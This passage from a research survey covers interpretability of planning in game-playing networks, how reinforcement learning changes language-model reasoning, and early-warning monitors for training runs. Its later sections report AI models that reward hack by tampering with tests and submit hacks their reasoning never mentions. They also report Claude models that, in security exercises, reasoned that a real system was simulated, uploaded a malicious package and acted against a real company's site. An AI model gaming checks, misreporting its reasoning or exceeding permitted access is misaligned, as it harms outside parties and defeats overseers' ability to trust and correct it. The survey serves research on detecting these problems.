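Networks trained on games other than Sokoban also represent future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The full program searches through possible continuations, but the study used only the network, a transformer with 109 million parameters that suggests a move in a single pass.

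The experiment used puzzles in which the value of the first move depends on what follows. In one, White gives up a knight, Black takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should affect its choice of the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching, replacing the activations at one square at a time with those from a board that differed in one detail, such as the position of a piece. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's square, lowered them by an average of only 0.55.

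One attention head often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Deleting that single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose its current move, which meets the third criterion. The evidence does not meet the second, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not show the network comparing it with others. They kept 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, discarding those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela failed to solve, so the result does not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studied the same finished network, so it could not show when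 the ability appeared during training either.

Look-ahead can also be present without deciding the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead had failed on them or had worked normally and been overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. The third criterion can therefore hold on some inputs and fail on others. If further training changed only how often look-ahead was overridden, the network would play differently with the same look-ahead mechanism.

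### Choosing what to look for

All the probe results depend on choosing the right properties to probe for. Bush and colleagues also tried a more obvious property, the action the agent will take at each of the next ten steps. These probes took a layer's entire memory as input and had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, but they did only slightly better than the raw-board baseline. A team that tried only these probes could easily have concluded that the agent had no plan.

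Choosing which property to look for was harder in Mini PacMan, a game in which the agent eats food and avoids ghosts. Bush and colleagues found little evidence of the property they had used for the agent's steps in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but they consider this only a correlate of whatever the agent plans with. They had more success with other Sokoban agents, including a ResNet, a common design with no memory between moves. The choice is unusually easy in Sokoban because a plan is a route on a grid and the network has a matching grid of activations. A language model's plans have no such obvious layout.

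AI systems may be able to take over some of this trial and error. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) asked a team of AI agents whether the trained Sokoban agent forms internal plans. The team was given the trained agent, but no internet access and none of the findings from the original study, which Chung co-wrote. Over three runs, it recovered an average of 8.33 of the study's 11 main findings, or 75.8 per cent. It did best at finding suitable probes, did less well on interventions, and did not discover that the agent plans in both directions. Other AI research systems recovered between 6.1 and 19.2 per cent. Du and Chung attribute much of this gap to those systems choosing unsuitable probe targets early on.

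The result may overstate the AI team's ability, because the underlying language models could have been trained on the original paper. The team also knew from the question to look for plans, a hint that an evaluator monitoring a training run for unknown changes would not have.

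## Does reinforcement learning give language models a new way of reasoning?

The Sokoban agent learned to plan from rewards alone. Developers now train language models with rewards too, on tasks whose answers a program can check. The program compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs tests on code. Nobody grades the reasoning that leads to the answer, so training can change how the model reaches it.

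### How rewards shape written reasoning

A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The optimiser compares each reward with the rest of the group:
   advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
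4. It raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, analysed what this does to a habit that appears in only some attempts, such as checking the answer. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and the habit appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain it gives a push proportional to:

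k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and the model checks its answer in 3 of the successes and 3 of the failures, the push toward checking is 3/4 − 3/12 = 0.5, so the habit becomes more common. An invalid shortcut that appears in 1 success and 6 failures gets a push of 1/4 − 6/12 = −0.25 and becomes less common. The formula doesn't depend on how the network produces either habit internally.

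Models trained to reason write at length before they answer, and they often backtrack. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) describes backtracking as exploring an alternative after following a line of reasoning or reaching a candidate answer, often with a word such as "Wait". Developers can produce this style by reinforcement learning or by distillation, which fine-tunes a model on reasoning that another model wrote. The two methods seem to change a model's internals differently.

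### Could the model already solve the problems?

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a central debate over whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning abilities or brings out ones that the model acquired in pretraining. The usual behavioural test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model could solve a problem in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, the training may only have made it succeed more often.

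Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then gave the original model 64 attempts at each. It succeeded on 23.5 per cent of attempts and solved every problem at least once.

Abdulsalam and colleagues got the opposite result by designing problems that the old method could not solve in the space available. They pretrained a transformer on an artificial grammar that lets the model replace, for example, "dff" with "b", or "b" with "dff", one step at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to a single target symbol. On the harder problems, the shortest step-by-step solution did not fit into the 256 tokens the model could write.

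The model learned to merge steps. If "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", it could write "bae → a" directly. These merged steps became more common from about iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 held-out problems and none of the 32 hardest, while the trained model could reliably solve the hard ones within 16 attempts. A model fine-tuned only on its own successful attempts also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar gain when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

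The two findings are compatible because the original model could already solve one set of problems but largely could not solve the other. Neither finding shows that the original model had no chance of producing a solution. A solution with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt would appear at least once in 1,024 attempts only about 10 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning also cannot reward an answer that the model never produces.

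Both tests also measure behaviour. When the model writes "bae → a", it might be working out the middle step internally, or it might have memorised the shortcut as another rule. Abdulsalam and colleagues classified the written steps and did not examine activations, so either is possible.

### Learning when to reason

The strongest internal evidence that reinforcement learning draws on existing abilities comes from adding them back by hand. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids of a base model, which has had only pretraining, and a reasoning model made from it:

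1. They recorded the reasoning model's activations for each sentence it wrote, and used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step.
2. For each kind, they trained a vector that makes the base model take that kind of step when they add it to its activations.
3. The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

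They measured how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid recovered:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

These are the results on one mathematics test for three reasoning models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
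| R1-Distill | distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| QwQ | reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |

Across all sizes and tests, recovery averaged about 76 per cent for models trained only with reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for those that had learned from written examples of reasoning (distillation). Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new mechanisms or changes existing ones.

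Their controls support the first part. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens, too few to determine the answers. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent in the two models tested, and replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the hybrids worse than the base models. The second part is less certain because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, low recovery could also mean that the vectors were poorly fitted.

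The hybrid also leaves open the hardest question, which is how a model computes when to intervene, because it uses the full reasoning model at every token to make that decision. If a model could always evaluate consequences but started doing so routinely only after training, that change would fit the phrase "learning when". The shift would be important to a safety evaluator, but a search for new features might not detect it.

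Ward and colleagues found a representation that was already present in a base model but had gained a new use in a reasoning model. They ran the base model on text the reasoning model had written, and calculated a direction from its activations on the tokens shortly before each instance of backtracking. Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more. Adding it to the base model did not, even though the corresponding directions in the two models were similar (cosine similarity 0.74). A probe could therefore find the same direction before and after training without detecting that later layers had begun to respond to it.

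That experiment covered one distilled model. The direction was also active in many places where the model did not backtrack, so it is at most part of the mechanism. But small interventions can have large effects. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that training a single vector at one layer recovers much of the gain from full fine-tuning, and that this works for many different layers.

### Comparing checkpoints

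Experiments on finished models can't show when a change happened. Du and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through GRPO training on mathematics, using 13 checkpoints. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints, which keeps each feature's direction fixed while still capturing features that appear late. They measured each feature's drift as its average strength at the end of training minus its average strength at the start.

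The changes were gradual and small. About ten features accounted for most of them, and the largest drift rose from 0.013 in layer 6 to 0.060 in layer 27, close to the output. The features that grew responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas, while those that shrank responded more to the content of the problems.

To find out what these features contributed, Du and colleagues added the growing ones to the original model:

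| | Correct answer in the required format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original model with added features | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

The gain in correct answers, regardless of format, was much smaller, so most of the early improvement came from presenting answers in a format the grader could read. Reasoning improved more slowly. After 2,000 further steps, the share of correct answers in any format had risen from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

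This later gain is harder to explain. Du and colleagues found that removing a set of arithmetic features badly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, but adding them to the original model recovered little of the improvement. They suggest that reasoning depends on a computation sustained over many tokens, which a fixed vector cannot supply. They also measure drift mainly at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so they could miss changes that occur only while it reasons.

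Other studies have also found that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained models both ways from the same base and on the same data, then compared them with crosscoders. Supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialised features that soon stabilised, while reinforcement learning changed fewer features, which kept evolving. To find the features that mattered, Shi and colleagues looked at questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right. Disabling a small set of these features made the trained model worse on several kinds of task, and amplifying them improved the base model.

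A small overall change can still involve many components. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a circuit of 297 attention heads had about 296 after reinforcement learning, but kept only about 68 per cent of the original heads. Counting heads would have missed this turnover. The turnover doesn't necessarily mean that the algorithm changed, though, because the earlier work on Pythia showed that heads can exchange roles while the algorithm stays the same.

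Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, mapped circuits every 100 steps and found even more turnover. During GRPO, attention heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, whereas supervised fine-tuning added heads that mostly stayed. Halving the activity of one group of heads lowered the original model's score on a difficult mathematics exam from 13.3 to 3.3 per cent (from four correct answers to one, out of only 30), but raised its scores on two other tests. Each circuit contains only the highest-scoring connections, so a very small change could move a head near the cut-off in or out. Park and colleagues emphasise the new heads, but conclude that GRPO mostly improves the use of existing pathways.

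Of these studies, one on Tic-Tac-Toe comes closest to testing for planning. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose the best move, as determined by a complete search of the game. The trained models chose it between 27 and 76 per cent of the time, compared with at most 8 per cent for the original models, even when those were forced to use the right answer format.

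Nagar and Tan then grouped board positions by several properties and measured how cleanly the groups separated along the main axis of a map of the activations. A higher number means a cleaner separation. For the best model, in layer 12:

| Property of the board | Before training | Midway | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 366 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 1,686 | 2,330 |
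| Strategic situation, such as a need to block | 82 | 181 | 194 |
| Symmetry group | 26 | 9 | 12 |

One paper concludes that reinforcement learning made the model better at using information already explicit in the prompt, but did not give it strategic reasoning. The models' behaviour partly supports this. When a game board was rotated or reflected, they chose the corresponding move only about 57 per cent of the time, although ties between equally good moves could explain some of the inconsistency.

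The internal evidence is less decisive. The score for strategic situations more than doubled, and a main axis, like CKA, can miss a mechanism that accounts for little of the variation. Nagar and Tan also tested for categories of position rather than the model's own future moves. That choice can matter a lot. In the Sokoban work, probes for the wrong property almost missed a plan that was there.

### When models learn to cheat

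A program that checks answers also rewards any cheating it cannot detect. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in its task, for example by tampering with the tests its code must pass. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that models which learned to reward hack also became misaligned on unrelated evaluations. The models learned about the hacks from their prompts or from fine-tuning on invented documents, then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks worked.

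The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and got mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models. All four learned to cheat under most settings when the prompt described the hacks, even though it also asked them not to cheat. Only the Olmo models learned to cheat with invented documents alone.

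Misalignment did not reliably follow. Among the models trained on documents alone, the highest overall score was 12.8 per cent, in one run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. That figure matches an average over six tests, and one test, Frame Colleague, contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points. A comparison model that had the same training with the hacks disabled also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which made the increase less certain. The increase was clearer in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, but that model's score had already risen after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this effect. When Golechha and colleagues combined both ways of teaching the hacks, one GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned.

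These are all measurements of behaviour. A model that behaves worse on unrelated tests has probably changed in some general way, but the scores don't show whether it acquired a goal, adopted a different character or learned something else. The model's written reasoning is also unreliable evidence. In some runs, the model worked on an honest solution in its reasoning and then submitted a hack without mentioning it. Golechha and colleagues saw this more often when they penalised the model for moving far from its original outputs.

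### Biased reasoning in Claude models

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

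Anthropic identified recklessness and biased reasoning as problems. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. In one run, Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to fresh copies of it, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly treated about 1 per cent that way.

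Anthropic then wrote 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning and ran them on its production models from Claude 4 onwards. An automated grader scored each run from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.0, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Mythos 5 did not have the worst score, although it took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs of a simulated security exercise, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for the two newer models.

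Anthropic also tested saved checkpoints from reinforcement learning. Opus 5's average improved from 4.4 early in training to 1.9 midway and 1.7 late, while Mythos 5.1's was low throughout. Milder biased reasoning appeared in about 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes across five models and did not become more common during training. These results count against the simplest explanation, that reinforcement learning steadily rewarded the habit. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

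Anthropic found that training could reduce the problem. A checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning had an average score of 5.2. Continuing from that checkpoint, the final Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Another version scored 2.8 after training on more tasks that reward appropriate behaviour, such as giving up when the only way forward is forbidden. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to remove some of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5.

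Anthropic made these comparisons after the misalignment had already developed. It says that its audits before release did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe, and that it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely across training runs. It could reconstruct the trend from saved checkpoints only once it knew what to look for.

The internal evidence is much weaker. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, on the transcripts of the incidents. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the description indicated that the environment was real. These descriptions can contain invented details, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state. Anthropic reports no such descriptions from earlier checkpoints, so the result cannot show whether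 a mismatch developed during training.

### What would show consequentialist reasoning?

There is good evidence that a language model can work towards a word it has not yet written. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led to that word, so the choice of ending shaped the words before it.

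The plan influences the output, which meets one part of the three-part test used for Sokoban, but the experiment does not show that the model evaluates its options. It also used a finished model, so it cannot show when the ability appeared or whether reinforcement learning contributed to it.

Anthropic's assessment of the security incidents tested whether consequences mattered to the models by replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and recording what each model did next. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of a real target made it more likely to say the target might be real, from about 11 per cent of the time to 88 per cent. But it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way, and only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from using its original route. Claude Opus 4.7 responded instead to whether it had permission.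 It acted against a real company's website in about 69 per cent of replays, and in 67 per cent with extra evidence that the company was real. This fell to 23 per cent after a notice forbidding access, and to zero after a direct instruction.

These results fit more than one explanation. Mythos 5 might have continued out of habit, without weighing consequences. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent when placed three turns earlier. Or the model might have given great weight to one consequence, completing the exercise, and little to harm to outsiders. Opus 4.7 might have been following a rule or predicting that forbidden actions would count against it.

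A better test would edit the model's predicted outcome, like marking a corridor as blocked in the maze program's internal map. Suppose a model tampers with a test file because it expects the tampering to earn a reward. If researchers could lower that expectation in its activations, without changing the prompt or the model's knowledge of how to cheat, the model should stop and look for another method, whereas a model that cheats out of habit should continue. Raising the expected reward of a different action should make the model prefer that action, and random changes of the same size should have neither effect. To find when the shift happened, researchers would repeat the test at each checkpoint on the same inputs.

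The hard part is finding a direction that represents the expected result and little else. A feature for goals, rewards or graders would not be enough, because it might only reflect the topic of the input text.

None of these studies ran such a test or followed consequentialist reasoning inside a language model across checkpoints. Nagar and Tan came closest by following strategic concepts through training, but they did not look for predicted consequences. Golechha and colleagues have released checkpoints from their experiments, including those from a run for which they measured cheating and misalignment throughout training. Researchers could use these checkpoints to look for an expectation of reward inside the model and find out whether that expectation starts to control the model's choices before, during or after the rise in cheating.

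## Do internal signals give warning before behaviour changes?

Developers could use internal signals in three ways. In retrospective detection, researchers examine saved checkpoints after training to work out when a mechanism formed. In live detection, software measures each checkpoint as it arrives and raises an alarm if something has changed. In forecasting, researchers predict a change in behaviour, sometimes before training begins. Retrospective detection comes too late to pause the run, but most of the evidence so far comes from it.

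### Recall circuits form before factual knowledge

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers wrote the biographies from sentence templates and kept some of each person's templates back for testing, so a model could not pass the test by remembering whole sentences.

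The researchers measured the loss on the words that state an attribute. A model that knows how common each birthplace is, but nothing about individuals, cannot get its loss below a certain limit. With 100 equally common birthplaces, for example, the limit would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A lower loss requires knowledge of particular people.

The loss fell quickly to this limit, stayed there for a long plateau, and then fell again as the models learned facts about individuals. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the models were completing a circuit with three parts:

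1. Early attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token.
2. MLP layers use the name to look up what the model has stored about that person.
3. Late attention brings the relevant attribute to the position where the model has to state it.

The first part appeared within a few hundred steps. The third developed slowly, with attention from the attribute back to the name rising throughout the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues argue that this slow development explains the delay, because until the later attention layers attend to the name, the training signal from a wrong birthplace spreads over irrelevant words and the model learns little about the person.

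To test this, researchers trained new models from scratch, replacing each new model's attention patterns with those from one checkpoint of an original model. Patterns from later in the plateau generally made the new models learn faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau altogether. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the original model was attending to the type of attribute at that stage and neglecting the name.

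This is good evidence that something useful was forming while the loss was flat. It does not fully explain the plateau, which also appeared in recurrent networks. Nor could a developer use growing attention to names to predict when the plateau will end, since that depends on the data, and plateaus were shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. A warning could still be useful here, because the models began to give overconfident answers about unfamiliar people as soon as they learned facts about familiar ones.

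### How much warning do internal signals give?

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured lead times with a signal that requires no knowledge of the circuit. The commutator defect measures how much the order of two training steps matters:

defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB denotes the weights after a step on batch A and then one on batch B, θ_BA denotes the weights after the same steps in the opposite order, g_A and g_B are the gradients, and η is the step size. The order makes no difference if a step on either batch leaves the other batch's gradient unchanged.

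Xu trained transformers to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions (a task called SCAN) and to track the depth of nested brackets. Of 29 runs, 27 grokked, and in 26 of those the defect rose before grokking. The remaining run had no valid lead time. In earlier work on modular arithmetic, the lead was 600 to 1,600 steps. At slow learning rates, the lead was 90 to 97 per cent of the time to grokking, so a rise in the defect is a sign that generalisation may be coming but hardly narrows down when.

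Xu also fitted a formula to the SCAN runs:

lead time = 0.149 × (steps until grokking)^1.18

The formula gives a lead of about 970 steps for a run that groks after 1,700 steps. For the slowest run, which grokked after 115,000 steps, it gives a lead of about 140,000, which would put the warning before the start of training. The formula therefore cannot hold for long runs. It also requires the grokking time, which a developer does not know during a live run.

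Another of Xu's signals, the share of weight movement along a single direction, fell before grokking in modular arithmetic and the bracket task but after grokking in SCAN, so the order of events can vary between tasks.

The most detailed lead times for reward hacking come from Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let the model return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same tasks and programs and tracked its ability to judge whether a program is correct, predict whether the flawed tests will accept it, and explain how the program exploits those tests.

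| Ability | Step when it appears in activations | Step when it appears in answers to direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting acceptance | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining the exploit | 96 | 103 |

Sustained cheating began around step 164, when at least a quarter of the model's solutions were hacks in two consecutive evaluations. A score that counts how often the model showed all three abilities in its answers crossed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier. The score also helped predict later cheating beyond what the current rate of cheating could predict. Checkpoints that cheated less than 5 per cent of the time but had high scores went on to cheat 37 per cent of the time 20 steps later, compared with 25 per cent for checkpoints that had low scores but already cheated 15 to 30 per cent of the time.

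The score seems to measure whether a model can cheat more than whether it intends to cheat soon. When Beigi and colleagues moved a cheating model to the complete tests, its rate of cheating fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but its score stayed near 0.73. Before the switch, even a score of 0.55 had been followed by sustained cheating within about 20 steps. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have missed this lasting change in the model.

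This work comes close to following consequentialist reasoning through training, because predicting whether tests will accept a program means predicting a consequence. Removing the directions for all three abilities from the activations lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding accuracy. But because all three were removed together, the result does not show that expected acceptance drove the model's choices.

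The signals found so far differ in how much researchers had to know before they could measure them:

| Internal signal | Later change in behaviour | Lead | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | grokking | about 8,000 epochs | the finished circuit |
| Syntactic attention | better grammar | under 10,000 steps | which words are grammatically related |
| Attention to names | recall of facts | up to the length of the plateau | that the name determines the answer |
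| Commutator defect | grokking | 600 steps to most of the run | nothing about the circuit |
| Activations for explaining exploits | reward hacking | 68 steps | a later checkpoint that already cheats |
| Combined score from direct questions | reward hacking | about 40 steps | examples of the cheating |

### Forecasting a change before it happens

Some forecasts need no internal signal. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, predicted when larger models would gain an ability that smaller ones lacked. They described a model's score on a task as:

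score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss. The score stays at B, close to guessing, until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises at a rate set by A. Fine-tuning a model on the task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, meaning in a weaker model. The more fine-tuning examples D, the larger the shift, which follows what Snell and colleagues call an emergence law:

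E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, fitted the law, and extrapolated to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. Checkpoints of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters then supplied the true answer. On all four tasks, the predicted point was within 0.1 nats of the true one. To find out how early the method worked, they left out the later checkpoints:

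| Task | Extra training compute before the ability appeared |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The larger models already existed, so these were tests on held-out data, not predictions about the future. Snell and colleagues did make one open prediction, that Llama 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of coding problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they had no Llama 2 model that large to test it on. The method also needs a named task with training examples, which nobody has for an unfamiliar kind of reasoning. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability that is already there.

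*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a learned reward model stands in for human judgement. According to Barez and colleagues, it classifies the changes between successive checkpoints as reward hacking, collapse or one of two other kinds of failure. It then predicts future reward hacking with an AUC of 0.82 from diagnostics such as the reward model's uncertainty, how far the trained model has moved from its earlier outputs, and how varied its outputs are.

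An AUC of 0.82 is well above chance but would be hard to act on. If the scores before hacking and at other times follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would catch about 36 per cent of the checkpoints that precede hacking. If there were 100 such checkpoints among 1,000, the developer would get about 36 correct alarms and 45 false ones.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, forecast the onset of hacking before a run starts. Their simulator gives each coding problem three probabilities, for a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It draws imaginary attempts, then updates the probabilities in a way learned from real runs. In simplified form:

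new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

The factor α strengthens or weakens existing habits, and β lets cheating on one problem spread to others. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. They defined onset as the first step where at least half the attempts were hacks. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average, and the predicted order of the set-ups had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual order.

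They then used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the training problems, and trained real models on them. Hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orderings. The prediction came before these runs took place. But the simulator uses only behaviour, on known problems with loopholes that a program can already detect.

### The objection that the evidence is retrospective

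Barez and colleagues object that nearly all demonstrations of internal early warning are retrospective. Researchers analyse a finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and apply it to earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues make the same objection to work on the LLC and conclude that early-warning signals need prospective tests before anyone relies on them.

A metric unrelated to a behaviour can look like an early warning if researchers choose it in hindsight. Suppose 50 such metrics each jump once, at a random point in training. If the behaviour changes halfway through, about 25 of them will have jumped first, and a researcher who searches afterwards for the most convincing early signal will find one among them.

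The objection applies to Beigi and colleagues' activation results, because they built their directions from the model at step 200, after sustained cheating had begun. Their direct questions do not depend on a later checkpoint, but they chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the whole curve, and they call it descriptive. The objection applies less to Xu's result, because the rule for declaring an onset came from the earlier work on modular arithmetic and Xu could have applied it live to the new tasks. The two runs that never grokked are too few to show how often the rule gives false alarms.

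Developers also have to act on a warning. Barez and colleagues describe a loop in which developers monitor a quantity, decide in advance what range is acceptable and what to do if the quantity leaves it, intervene when it does, and check that the problem does not return. No published system runs this whole loop at scale. Persona vectors come closest, because they offer a tool for each step during fine-tuning.

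### How a live detector would decide

A live detector needs a baseline, a threshold and a rule for deciding when a change is real. The baseline is the average and standard deviation of a metric during ordinary training, measured on a fixed set of inputs. Many metrics drift steadily as a model learns, so developers would have to subtract the expected trend, preferably estimated from earlier runs of the same kind.

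Xu's rule is a simple example. It triggers an alarm when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements. The fixed threshold of 20 prevents small defects from triggering an alarm when the baseline is close to zero.

A change-point rule adds up evidence over several checkpoints. A standard one, called CUSUM, first converts each reading to z, the number of standard deviations above the baseline, and then keeps a running total:

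new total = max(0, old total + z − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when the total passes 5. If a real change raises the metric by one standard deviation, the total grows by about 0.5 per checkpoint, so the alarm goes off after about 10 checkpoints. A rule that waits for a single reading three standard deviations above the baseline would take about 44. With independent, normally distributed noise, both rules give a false alarm once in several hundred checkpoints.

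### Fifty metrics, 200 checkpoints

Once in several hundred checkpoints is rare for one metric but not for many. A normally distributed reading exceeds its average by three standard deviations with probability 0.00135. A developer who tracks 50 metrics over 200 checkpoints takes 10,000 readings, so even if nothing changes:

expected false alarms = 50 × 200 × 0.00135 ≈ 13

A short baseline makes this much worse, because the average and standard deviation are also uncertain. If the developer estimates them from ten checkpoints, the expected number rises to about 94.

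Raising the threshold to 4.4 standard deviations would cut the chance of any false alarm in the whole run to about 5 per cent. But a real shift of three standard deviations would then cross the threshold only about 8 per cent of the time at any one checkpoint, down from half the time. Requiring two consecutive crossings at the original threshold reduces sensitivity less, and if the noise is independent between checkpoints, it lowers the expected number of false alarms from 13 to about 0.02.

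Real noise is unlikely to be independent across checkpoints or metrics. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so an unusual reading often persists, and the second crossing is weaker evidence than it is in the calculation. Related metrics also tend to move together. This correlation between metrics does not change the expected 13 false alarms, but it makes them occur in clusters, so five metrics crossing at once may reflect a single chance fluctuation.

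The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Barez and colleagues describe work on forecasting which training texts a model will memorise. In that case, developers can accept many false alarms, because a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, while a miss means training a full model that leaks the text. Pausing a large training run is far more expensive, and a team that has investigated a dozen false alarms may not take the next alarm seriously.

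### Checkpoint spacing and differences between runs

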